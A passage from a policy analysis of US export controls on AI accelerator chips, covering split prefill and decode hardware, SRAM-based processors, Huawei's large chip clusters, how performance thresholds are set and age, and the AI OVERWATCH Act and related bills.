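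The November rule limits quantity directly, but only within one data centre or linked group. A company could rent 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres, none of which would need a licence. It could not easily train one large model on all 7,570, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and would then probably count as linked. But it could serve a different group of users from each site, with a total memory bandwidth of about 36,000 terabytes per second. Sending each request automatically to the least busy site might count as balancing workloads, but assigning users to sites by region probably would not.

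## Chips designed for one stage of inference

The US limits rate each chip as if it ran a whole model by itself, but many large services now run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, since prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth. Ant Group divided its H20s this way. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek uses ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill when it serves V3. Once operators separate the stages, manufacturers can design chips that are good at only one of them.

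### What passes between the machines

The prefill machines send the decode machines the KV cache for the prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, each token adds 0.16 megabytes, so a 2,000-token prompt produces about 330 megabytes. A 400-gigabit network card moves that in about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for the prompt takes an H100 at least 141 milliseconds. A longer prompt increases both times, so the transfer remains a small part of the total. The prefill machines can also send the cache for one layer while they calculate the next.

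An ordinary data-centre network is therefore fast enough, and the two groups can use different chips if the software on both sides can read the same cache format. A buyer can then pair a chip that has slow memory with one that has slow arithmetic. The table compares three pairs of chips at their peak rates, assuming that each request has a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer and that the operator decodes 37 requests at a time. It ignores the time to read the cache.

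| Pair of chips | Prefill time per request | Decode time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H20s, each doing both stages | 946 ms | 237 ms | 1.7 |
| Two Ascend 950PRs, each doing both stages | 280 ms | 591 ms | 2.3 |
| One 950PR for prefill, one H20 for decode | 280 ms | 237 ms | 3.6 |

The mixed pair serves more than twice as many requests as the two H20s. With much larger batches, the two 950PRs could nearly match the mixed pair, but their users would get each token more slowly. Many Chinese companies already own H20s and can buy the 950PR from Huawei, so a US limit on the H20's arithmetic speed matters less to them in inference than the H20's specifications alone suggest.

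### Prefill chips with cheaper memory

In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) called it a "game changer" and argued that separating the stages reaches its full potential only when each stage has specialised hardware. *Rubin CPX*, a technical reference page, lists a planned 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 instead of HBM and a planned 4-bit speed of 30,000 trillion operations per second, which probably includes the gain from sparsity.

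If sparsity accounts for half of that speed and the memory reads about 2 terabytes per second, as commonly reported, the chip can perform 7,500 operations for each byte it reads. Prefill with 4-bit weights performs four operations per byte of weights for each token in the prompt. The GDDR7 would therefore be fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy on any prompt longer than about 1,900 tokens, and HBM would add little.

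The chip's current status is unclear. In March 2026, NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck told reporters that the company had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on faster decode. He said the chip was still a good idea, but that existing GPUs could handle prefill for now because operators can easily spread that work over more GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026).

By early September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo was reporting that NVIDIA had restarted the Rubin CPX project and would begin production in the first quarter of 2027. According to Kuo, as reported in Li Jia's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new version has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, is almost as fast at arithmetic as NVIDIA's standard Rubin GPU, and would send the KV cache to the standard GPUs over Ethernet. But HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported in mid-November that NVIDIA had confirmed the chip's cancellation.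 That report is more recent, but it comes from a small Hungarian site and does not quote NVIDIA's statement. According to both reports, customers could not buy a Rubin CPX in 2026.

The two designs would have different consequences for export controls. A Chinese designer can build a chip like the original CPX without imported HBM, as Huawei appears to have done with the 950PR. A prefill chip with HBM4 would compete for HBM, which Chinese designers lack.

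### Processors that hold weights in SRAM

SRAM on the processor die is much faster than external DRAM but takes up much more space per byte. NVIDIA lists 500 megabytes of SRAM with 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each Groq 3 LPU, or language processing unit. Its Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and reads 19.2 terabytes per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The LPU reads its memory almost eight times as fast, but 576 LPUs would be needed to hold as much data as one Rubin GPU.

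NVIDIA licensed the LPU technology from the start-up Groq in a non-exclusive deal in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026). NVIDIA sells the chips in a rack called the LPX. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) lists the rack as having 256 LPUs, 128 gigabytes of SRAM, 40,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the LPX was in full production.

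LPUs could run a whole model alone, but Buck said a trillion-parameter model with long conversations would take dozens of racks. NVIDIA therefore splits decode itself between two types of chip. The GPUs keep the KV cache in their HBM and do the attention calculations, which compare the new token with earlier ones. The LPUs hold weights and calculate the expert layers. Buck said two LPX racks and one rack of Rubin GPUs could generate about 1,000 tokens per second for each user. The two LPX racks have only 256 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for a trillion weights even at 4 bits each, so some weights would presumably stay on the GPUs.

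This arrangement needs much closer coordination than sending a KV cache once per request, because the chips exchange intermediate results in every layer. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3, has about 16 microseconds for each layer, including transfers between the chips.

In tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, the LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second with a context of about 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA says that is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that NVIDIA's result came from a private, pre-release system, while the competing results came from services open to customers. However, ServeTheHome reports that total output per watt falls as operators move more of the work to LPUs, so GPUs remain the better choice when users can wait.

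Cerebras, another US company, makes a single processor out of almost an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 21,000 terabytes per second. According to *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter model needs four of these wafers. The paper also argues that communication becomes the main bottleneck, because Cerebras may spread one multiplication over 900,000 small cores, and data may need up to 1,000 hops to cross the wafer. It compares published results for Llama 3 70B, all with speculative decoding: 134 tokens per second for NVIDIA's H200, 1,678 for several hundred first-generation Groq chips and 2,148 for Cerebras.

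China could avoid the HBM control by using chips that store model weights in SRAM, but it would then need more logic silicon. At 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, 70 gigabytes of weights would fill 140 chips, before counting the KV cache. Making those chips would use a lot of SMIC's limited capacity for advanced logic.

### More DRAM bandwidth beside less arithmetic

Adiletta and colleagues propose a decode chip, the Reasoning Processing Unit (RPU), that keeps DRAM but has much less arithmetic hardware. They found that the H100 is poorly suited to decode. When Llama 70B was split across four H100s with a batch size of 32, the chips drew 90 percent of their rated power during prefill but only 34 percent during decode. Decode also used only 32 percent of the chips' peak memory bandwidth, partly because each chip's share of a weight matrix was too small to keep the memory fully occupied.

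A second problem is that HBM has more capacity than fast decode can use. A stack of HBM3E holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,280 gigabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 37 milliseconds. An operator who wants a token every 3 milliseconds can use only about 8 percent of the capacity. A stack of HBM-CO, the paper's proposed memory, holds 768 megabytes and delivers 256 gigabytes per second, so a chip can read all of it in 3 milliseconds. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that HBM-CO would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte as HBM3E but provide five times as much bandwidth per dollar.

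An RPU package contains four small compute dies and eight of these memory stacks, with a total memory bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second. It can perform 32 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 295 for an H100 at 16 bits. Together, the small dies also have more edge length for memory connections than one large die of the same total area would.

The RPU results are simulated, and nobody has built the chip or its memory. A simulated system that draws the same power as four H100s generates tokens 45 times as fast as they do for a single user of Llama 3 405B. Its 77 packages together have about 12 times the peak memory bandwidth of the four H100s, so the remaining factor of nearly four has to come from using that bandwidth better. For smaller Llama models, the advantage shrinks to about 15 to 20 times at larger batches. The design assumes a 2-nanometre manufacturing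 process, so a Chinese version would perform worse.

### Large groups of weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them and connecting them with fast links. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one group in which every chip can exchange data directly with every other. Together, the chips have about 1,230 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, twice that of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, and about 1.6 times the NVIDIA system's 16-bit arithmetic speed. The disadvantage is power use, which SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 to be almost four times that of the NVIDIA system.

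Huawei engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 with prefill and decode on separate 910C chips, and reported in 2025 that each prefill chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second and each decode chip generated 1,943 output tokens per second. The prefill figure is 6 percent higher than the one LMSYS measured per H100, and the decode figure is 11 percent lower, although the tests differed in many details. The 910C did better than its specifications would suggest. The fast links between chips probably contributed, since models like R1 constantly send tokens from one chip to another.

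The Huawei decode result is for a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second because the chip could serve far fewer users at a time.

Huawei has announced larger successors. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for late 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, and the Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, connects 15,488 newer chips. Memory supply will limit how many of these systems Huawei can build. Epoch AI estimates 320,000 950DTs for 2026, which would be enough for 39 Atlas 950s if all the chips were used in them.

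### The four designs against the export limits

The table applies the 3A090 thresholds and the January 2026 ceilings to one example of each design, except SRAM, which has two (Groq and Cerebras). It includes the Huawei chip only for comparison, since Huawei does not need a US licence under 3A090 to sell it within China.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Status under 3A090 | January ceiling it fails |
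|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX, original design | ~60,000 | at least 70 | ~2,000 | Paragraph a | TPP |
| Groq 3 LPU | ~9,800 | at least 11 | Well below 6,500 | Paragraph a | Neither |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | ~2,000,000 | ~43 | None on the wafer | Paragraph a | TPP |
| RPU, one package | ~1,020 | ~25 | ~2,050 | Outside | Not applicable |
| Ascend 910C | ~12,000 | ~9 | ~3,200 | Paragraph a | Neither |

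Some of these values are rough. The densities for the CPX and the LPU assume a single die as large as the usual optical equipment can print. The Cerebras figures use the company's advertised 16-bit speed, which may include sparsity, but the wafer would exceed the TPP ceiling even at a tenth of that speed. The RPU's density comes from the amount of die edge given in the paper.

The LPU's 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth comes from SRAM, so it doesn't count toward total DRAM bandwidth. The rack also contains 12 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM used in servers, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*. That is about 47 gigabytes per LPU, and even eight DDR5 channels per LPU would provide only around 400 gigabytes per second. The LPU therefore looks weaker than an H200 by the January measures, although it can read its SRAM 31 times as fast as the H200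 can read its DRAM.

The LPU needs a licence anyway because of its TPP. It might not qualify for case-by-case review, since the January rule's summary limits that policy to chips already on sale in the United States at the time.

A designer could probably keep an SRAM chip outside 3A090 altogether. One of the hypothetical chips that Davies and colleagues study has 117 terabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth and performs 1,130 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is about 9,000, and on an 800-square-millimetre die its density is about 11, so it falls under paragraph a. But single-user decode with 8-bit weights needs only two operations per byte, which at this bandwidth is 234 trillion per second. Cutting the chip's arithmetic to that rate would lower its TPP to about 1,870 and its density to 2.3, putting it outside both paragraphs without slowing single-user decode.

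Such a chip would be inefficient for large batches, and an operator would need more than a hundred of them, connected by fast links, to run a 70-billion-parameter model. The LPU's links carry 2.5 terabytes per second, more than twice the reported limit on input and output bandwidth in the April 2025 letters. A limit on interconnect bandwidth could therefore cover an SRAM chip that falls below the limits on TPP, density and DRAM bandwidth.

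The RPU falls outside 3A090 only if BIS counts each package separately. Adiletta and colleagues solder many packages onto one circuit board, and under CSET's reading of "integrated circuit", BIS would add up the packages' TPP. Two packages on one board would have a combined TPP of about 2,050 and the same performance density of 25, which would put them in paragraph a of 3A090. A designer could mount each package on its own plug-in module to avoid this, but the RPU relies on links shorter than 10 millimetres between packages.

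China would also have trouble obtaining the memory. An HBM-CO stack is smaller than an HBM3E stack but delivers as much bandwidth per millimetre of die edge, so its memory bandwidth density would be even higher. A seller would need a licence to ship HBM-CO to China, despite its tiny capacity.

### Whether memory bandwidth alone limits decode

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested the limits on decode with a mathematical model called LIMINAL. It starts from the same two times as the roofline model and adds the time that chips spend waiting for one another:

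time per token = the larger of (arithmetic time and memory time) + exposed waiting time

LIMINAL assumes that chips sharing layers through tensor parallelism synchronise three times per layer to combine partial results. Each synchronisation takes 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger one. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each token requires 378 synchronisations, which take about 0.08 milliseconds in the smaller group and 0.57 milliseconds in the larger one.

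Eight chips that each read 4 terabytes per second take 12.7 milliseconds to read the model's 405 gigabytes of weights. Synchronisation adds less than 1 percent to that time, so memory bandwidth is practically the only limit on decode speed for a single user on an ordinary eight-chip server.

The claim no longer holds with 128 chips. The table uses the LIMINAL formula for one user and ignores the KV cache. Davies and colleagues report 776 tokens per second for the case in the first row, with a short context.

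| Memory bandwidth per chip | Time per synchronisation | Reading weights | Synchronisation | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 1.5 µs | 0.79 ms | 0.57 ms | 740 |
| 16 TB/s | 1.5 µs | 0.20 ms | 0.57 ms | 1,310 |
| 4 TB/s | 0.2 µs | 0.79 ms | 0.08 ms | 1,150 |
| 16 TB/s | 0.2 µs | 0.20 ms | 0.08 ms | 3,660 |

Quadrupling only the memory bandwidth makes the group 1.8 times as fast, but speeding up synchronisation as well makes it five times as fast. Even with infinitely fast memory, synchronisations of 1.5 microseconds would limit the group to about 1,760 tokens per second.

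The LPX rack seems to confirm that memory bandwidth stops being the limit at very high speeds. ServeTheHome reports that one rack can generate 11,000 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits per weight, the rack's total SRAM bandwidth would be enough to read that model 1.3 million times per second. Most of the time must go to something other than reading weights, probably passing results between chips and waiting for earlier layers to finish.

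LIMINAL also supports Huawei's approach of joining many chips. Even if each synchronisation took 10 microseconds, 128 chips would generate about 220 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 80 for eight chips with fast links. The larger group would spend most of its time waiting, but its additional memory bandwidth would more than make up for the delay.

Memory capacity has little effect on how fast a system serves one user, but a large effect on how many users it can serve at once. At a context of 64,000 tokens, each user of Llama 3 405B needs 15.75 gigabytes for the KV cache, so 32 users need 504 gigabytes in addition to the weights. Davies and colleagues calculate that lengthening the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens reduces the total output of eight 96-gigabyte chips from 17,000 tokens per second to 519. Single-user speed falls only from 86 to 80 tokens per second. At the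 longer context, the eight chips have room for about 12 users instead of about 400.

In the study, arithmetic rarely limits performance. At small batch sizes, the chips use at most 1 percent of their main arithmetic capacity. However, DeepSeek-V3 becomes compute-bound at large batch sizes with short contexts, which agrees with Ant Group's results on the H20.

LIMINAL's estimates are optimistic for real hardware, because it assumes that chips use their full memory bandwidth and that software adds no delay. Actual systems can fall far short of this, as Adiletta and colleagues' measurement of 32 percent on H100s shows. The study also comes from NVIDIA, which sells DRAM-based chips and so has an interest in the finding that they are the most efficient overall. But NVIDIA has since adopted SRAM chips for its fastest service while keeping GPUs for the rest, which fits the study's conclusion that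 SRAM is worth its cost only at high speeds per user.

The study suggests that an export limit on memory bandwidth would mostly restrict services that run on small groups of chips at moderate speeds. Very fast services also depend on the delay in sending data between chips, which bandwidth figures do not measure. The number of long conversations a system can handle depends largely on memory capacity, which the January 2026 rule requires exporters to report but does not limit.

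## Proposals for choosing and revising the parameters

A rule that limits some properties of a chip leaves designers free to improve the others. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied how much designers can use that freedom to improve chips for running language models. The US limits cover total processing performance (TPP), performance density and bandwidth to other devices. Ning and Wentzlaff identified which chip features these limits constrain, then searched for the best designs that comply. Such a search varies features like the size of the arithmetic units, the amount of on-chip memory and the memory bandwidth, and estimates the speed of each combination.

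The optimised designs beat a restricted baseline chip by 4 percent in prefill and 27 percent in decode. The baseline was probably similar to the A100, since no design with a TPP below 4,800 could keep up with an H100 in prefill. The larger gain in decode fits the roofline model, because entry 3A090 limits a finished chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth.

*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), an earlier simulation from the same Princeton group, shows that decoding needs little arithmetic speed. One design, with 58 percent of the area of the A100's die, took 3.25 times as long to process a prompt but was only 0.1 percent slower at decoding. If prompt-processing time is inversely proportional to arithmetic speed, that design has a TPP of roughly 1,500, just below the 1,600 at which the density tests begin. *SPAD* (2025), a later paper from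 the group, describes a decode chip with 97 percent of an H100's decode performance and 36 percent less die area.

### Measures that predict performance

A hundred different chip designs with a TPP of 4,799 would generate tokens at very different speeds, because TPP does not determine memory bandwidth or on-chip memory. An official who knows only a chip's TPP can therefore predict its speed only within a wide range.

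Ning and Wentzlaff added limits on architectural features to the existing measures and checked how much this range shrank. The best combination made it 42.4 times narrower than it was with theoretical arithmetic speed alone. For example, if designs with the same theoretical speed took 10 to 52.4 milliseconds per token, an equally effective combination would narrow the range from 42.4 milliseconds to 1.

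That is the best result among the combinations they tried, and it does not show that the same measure would predict training speed, because it concerns only inference. The relation might also weaken once the measure became law. A company that wanted to sell in China would then have a reason to design chips that scored badly on the measure but performed well, and the designs in the study were not made under that incentive.

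### Separating gaming chips from AI chips

Under the October 2023 rule, a gaming card avoids the full licence requirement partly because of how its maker markets it. Ning and Wentzlaff argue that officials could replace this marketing test with limits on architectural features. The limits would allow good gaming chips but make any compliant chip inherently poor at AI.

Export controls could plausibly target matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, while traditional game graphics mostly use a chip's general-purpose cores. Designers can vary matrix speed and other arithmetic speed independently. For example, the prefill chip in *SPAD* has about twice the H100's matrix speed and half its other arithmetic speed, on a die of similar size. By commonly reported figures, removing the matrix units from an RTX 4090 would reduce its speed from about 330 trillion 16-bit operations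 per second to about 83 trillion.

Modern games use matrix units to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a strict limit on these units would make gaming cards worse. A limit on memory bandwidth would do less damage to current products, because gaming cards use GDDR memory and the RTX 4090 reads from memory at only about 1 terabyte per second. But it would not stop buyers from using gaming cards for prefill. An engineer could measure either property on a bench, unlike a seller's marketing intentions.

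### How fast fixed thresholds age

Even a good measure needs new thresholds as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, fitted exponential growth curves to data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.4 years. Among the top chips of each year, speed doubled every 1.32 years and bandwidth every 2.68 years.

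A fixed limit on arithmetic speed therefore falls behind the best chips about twice as fast as a fixed limit on memory bandwidth. The January 2026 ceilings are about 38 percent of the B300's TPP and 81 percent of its memory bandwidth. If the best chips kept improving at the rates above, then two years after the B300 the same ceilings would be about 13 percent of the best chip's TPP and 48 percent of its memory bandwidth.

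Actual products do not follow such trends closely. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the B300, an increase that would have taken more than three years at the trend rate. The January bandwidth ceiling is already down to 34 percent of the best chip's bandwidth.

A Chinese company held to a fixed limit falls further behind American buyers every year, so the limit becomes stricter over time if the government's goal is to keep Chinese companies behind American ones. If the goal is to keep a particular capability out of their reach, the limit becomes looser and does not work for long, because better software and shorter number formats let a company do more with each permitted chip.

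Ordinary products also catch up with a fixed threshold. An RTX 4080 would need to be 54 percent faster at arithmetic to reach a TPP of 4,800, which would take about 11 months at the rate data-centre chips improve.

BIS could raise the limits automatically each year. To keep pace with the typical data-centre chip, the TPP limit would have to rise by 62 percent a year and the bandwidth limit by 23 percent. After two years, the January limits would reach a TPP of about 55,000 and a bandwidth of about 9,800 gigabytes per second, almost high enough to admit a B300. Automatic increases would suit a government that wants to stay a fixed distance ahead, but not one that worries about what China could do with a given amount of computing power, however much the United States has by then.

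### Where the 23.6-fold gap comes from

Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated how much the controls limit buyers. For each year, they found the NVIDIA data-centre chip with the highest TPP that a company could buy in three scenarios, with no controls, under the 2022 rule, and under the rules in force in 2025. They compared these chips with the B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000.

Under the 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20, so the gap was 56,000 ÷ 2,368, or 23.6. After the US government decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, the gap fell to 56,000 ÷ 15,832, or 3.54. The gap under the 2022 rule was also 3.54, because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

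That last figure understates how permissive the 2022 rule was, because the study includes only chips that exist, and NVIDIA stopped designing chips for the 2022 test when BIS replaced it. If BIS had kept the test, NVIDIA could have sold a B300 with slower links, and there would have been no gap in TPP.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure:

| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
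|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| Peak 8-bit speed | ~15 times | ~2.3 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |
| Memory bandwidth | ~2.0 times | ~1.7 times |

The H200 decision therefore made a large difference to training and prefill but a small one to the decode speed of a single chip. The estimates assume that the controls work and that China has no comparable chips of its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last, and cite Britain's failure to keep textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution. That example is weak evidence on whether controls can cause a delay of a few years, which may be all that some supporters want.

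### All conditions, any condition or a weighted score

Officials also have to decide how to combine the properties they measure. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, while the reported limits in the April 2025 letters applied to any chip that met one. A third option is to add the properties into a single score.

To compare the three, suppose BIS sets a threshold of 4,800 for TPP and 3,000 gigabytes per second for DRAM bandwidth. The second number is only an illustration. The score gives the two properties equal weight, and a chip needs a licence if it scores 1 or more:

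score = 0.5 × (TPP ÷ 4,800) + 0.5 × (DRAM bandwidth ÷ 3,000)

The table applies these tests to three Hopper chips, the original design of NVIDIA's Rubin CPX prefill chip, and a gaming card. It does not account for any exemption for products not meant for data centres.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Both conditions | Either condition | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Caught | Caught | 2.2, caught |
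| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Not caught | Caught | 0.91, not caught |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Caught | Caught | 2.4, caught |
| Rubin CPX, original design | ~60,000 | ~2,000 | Not caught | Caught | 6.6, caught |
| RTX 4090 | ~5,285 | ~1,008 | Not caught | Caught | 0.72, not caught |

Requiring both conditions exempts the gaming card, but it also exempts the two specialised chips, which a buyer could combine into a strong inference system. This is also the easiest rule to design around. NVIDIA could keep the H100 outside the rule by cutting its memory bandwidth by about 10 percent, without reducing its arithmetic speed.

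Under the either-condition rule, a designer has to keep every property below its limit. The best exempt chip would have about 30 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and 90 percent of its memory bandwidth. But each added condition can catch more ordinary products. CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, published before the October 2023 rule, quotes the analyst Bill Drexel as saying that a test of computing power alone would be simpler than one that also includes interconnect, but warns that the simpler test could catch gaming chips, then a $40 billion market. BIS later avoided most of that harm with its data-centre criterion, so an either-condition rule depends on a good exemption.

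Adjusting the weights can make the score more precise for today's chips, but the new weights may not suit later ones. If memory bandwidth counts for 61 percent of the score instead of half, the rule covers all four AI chips and still exempts the RTX 4090. However, the H20 would then be so close to the threshold that NVIDIA could exempt it by reducing its bandwidth by less than 1 percent.

A score also lets a designer trade one property for another. With equal weights, a chip with the H20's arithmetic speed could have a memory bandwidth of up to about 4,500 gigabytes per second, and a prefill chip with a bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second could have a TPP of up to about 6,400. Both figures are well above the either-condition rule's limits. This favours specialised chips, a serious weakness now that operators run prefill and decode on separate machines.

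The right weights also change over time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's move from the A100 to the H100 raised the turning point of the roofline, so more decode work is limited by bandwidth. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubled about every two and a half years. BIS abandoned composite theoretical performance in 2006 partly because its formula no longer suited the machines it rated, and a new composite could become outdated for the same reason.

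For chips used in pairs or large groups, the either-condition rule seems the best of the three, provided officials can exempt gaming cards without making the rule easy to evade.

### Testing chips on a standard workload

BIS could instead require a laboratory to run a standard model on each chip, and set a limit on the number of tokens the chip processes. This would capture effects that no list of specifications can, such as the delay when chips wait for one another. It would also avoid relying on theoretical peak performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's figures assume a boosted clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly.

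But the result would depend heavily on the workload. The table estimates the time per request for the same 70-billion-parameter model, with a 2,000-token prompt and 37 requests decoded together. The estimates exclude the KV cache.

| Chip | 500-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.18 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| H100 | 0.42 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| H200 | 0.34 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

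The H100 is almost three times as fast as the H20 when answers are short, but the H20 is slightly faster when answers are as long as those reasoning models often produce. A test based on a typical chatbot from 2023 would have exempted the H20, while a test based on a reasoning model might have covered the H20 before the H100.

Software is a bigger problem for enforcement. BIS could not rely on the seller's code, so it would have to choose the software itself and keep updating it for chips from every manufacturer. Even then, after thousands of a chip had shipped, a better program could push it over the limit without any change to the hardware.

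BIS could still use such tests to choose thresholds while defining the legal limits by specifications. Ning and Wentzlaff propose something similar, using predicted performance to decide which architectural properties a rule should include. An exporter could then determine a chip's status from its design, and officials would revise the rule when tests showed that the specifications no longer predicted performance well.

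### Limits on total quantity

A cap on quantity deals with buyers who replace a few strong chips with many weak ones. It removes the gain from splitting a large chip into small ones, and it hardly affects a company that buys a handful of chips. But to enforce the cap, officials have to know who uses each chip long after it leaves the factory, and several exporters may supply the same buyer without knowing about one another.

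The November 2026 limit on remote computing counts only TPP, which favours chips with a lot of memory bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. BIS could add a second cap on total memory bandwidth. A cap of 2,500 terabytes per second would lower the limit for H100s only slightly, from 757 chips to 746, but would lower the limit for H200s from 757 to 520. H20s are currently outside the limit. If the bandwidth cap covered them, a data centre could use up to 625 for Chinese customers without a licence.

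Quantity caps and limits on each chip work best together. With only a cap, a buyer could use its whole allowance on the newest chips, which are better for tasks that need fast answers. A limit on each chip would not prevent a very large order.

### Parameters in bills before Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write such parameters into law. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and certain other countries. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, it covered chips such as the H20 through thresholds that included memory bandwidth. The act passed the Senate, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA lobbied with White House backing to remove it from that year's defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026)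 says the act's core principles went into the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that their sales will not delay American orders.

Its main successor is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast is the lead sponsor of the House version, introduced on December 18, 2025, according to *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a statement from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill shortly after BIS published the January rule.

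Banks and five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30. It covers everything in 3A090 and any data-centre chip that meets at least one of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, at least 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

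The bandwidth figures are the same as those Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers in April 2025. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists matching TPP, density and DRAM thresholds for the House version. The bill would therefore turn limits known only from a leak into public law and close the gap in 3A090 for chips with low processing performance but very fast memory.

Exporting covered chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia would require a licence. BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. All existing licences would end, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI.

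The Senate bill would also require BIS to refuse every licence for a stricter category of "restricted" chips. This category includes chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 21 or more. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limits are much lower and match the TPP and density conditions in the list above.

| Chip | Category in the April 2026 Senate bill | Deciding property |
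|---|---|---|
| H20 | Covered | DRAM bandwidth |
| H100 and H200 | Covered | TPP |
| B300 | Restricted | TPP |
| B30A with slower 4-bit arithmetic | Restricted | TPP and date of first sale |
| Rubin CPX, original design | Restricted | TPP |
| RTX 4090 | Excluded | Not designed or marketed for data centres |

The Hopper chips have a density of 19.4, so the limit of 21 seems designed to keep them out of the restricted category. The January rule left the workaround of slowing the B30A's 4-bit arithmetic partly open, but the sale date blocks it.

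The bill differs from the January rule in several ways, although Banks's office describes it as codifying that rule. The bill's restricted category has no equivalent to the rule's memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A new chip with a TPP of 1,500 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second would be covered but not restricted, so BIS could still license it. The bill also takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from the regulations in force on January 1, 2026. It does not define DRAM or interconnect bandwidth, so companies could argue again about which connections count.

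Two companion bills address the problem without setting new performance thresholds. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that all three bills would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

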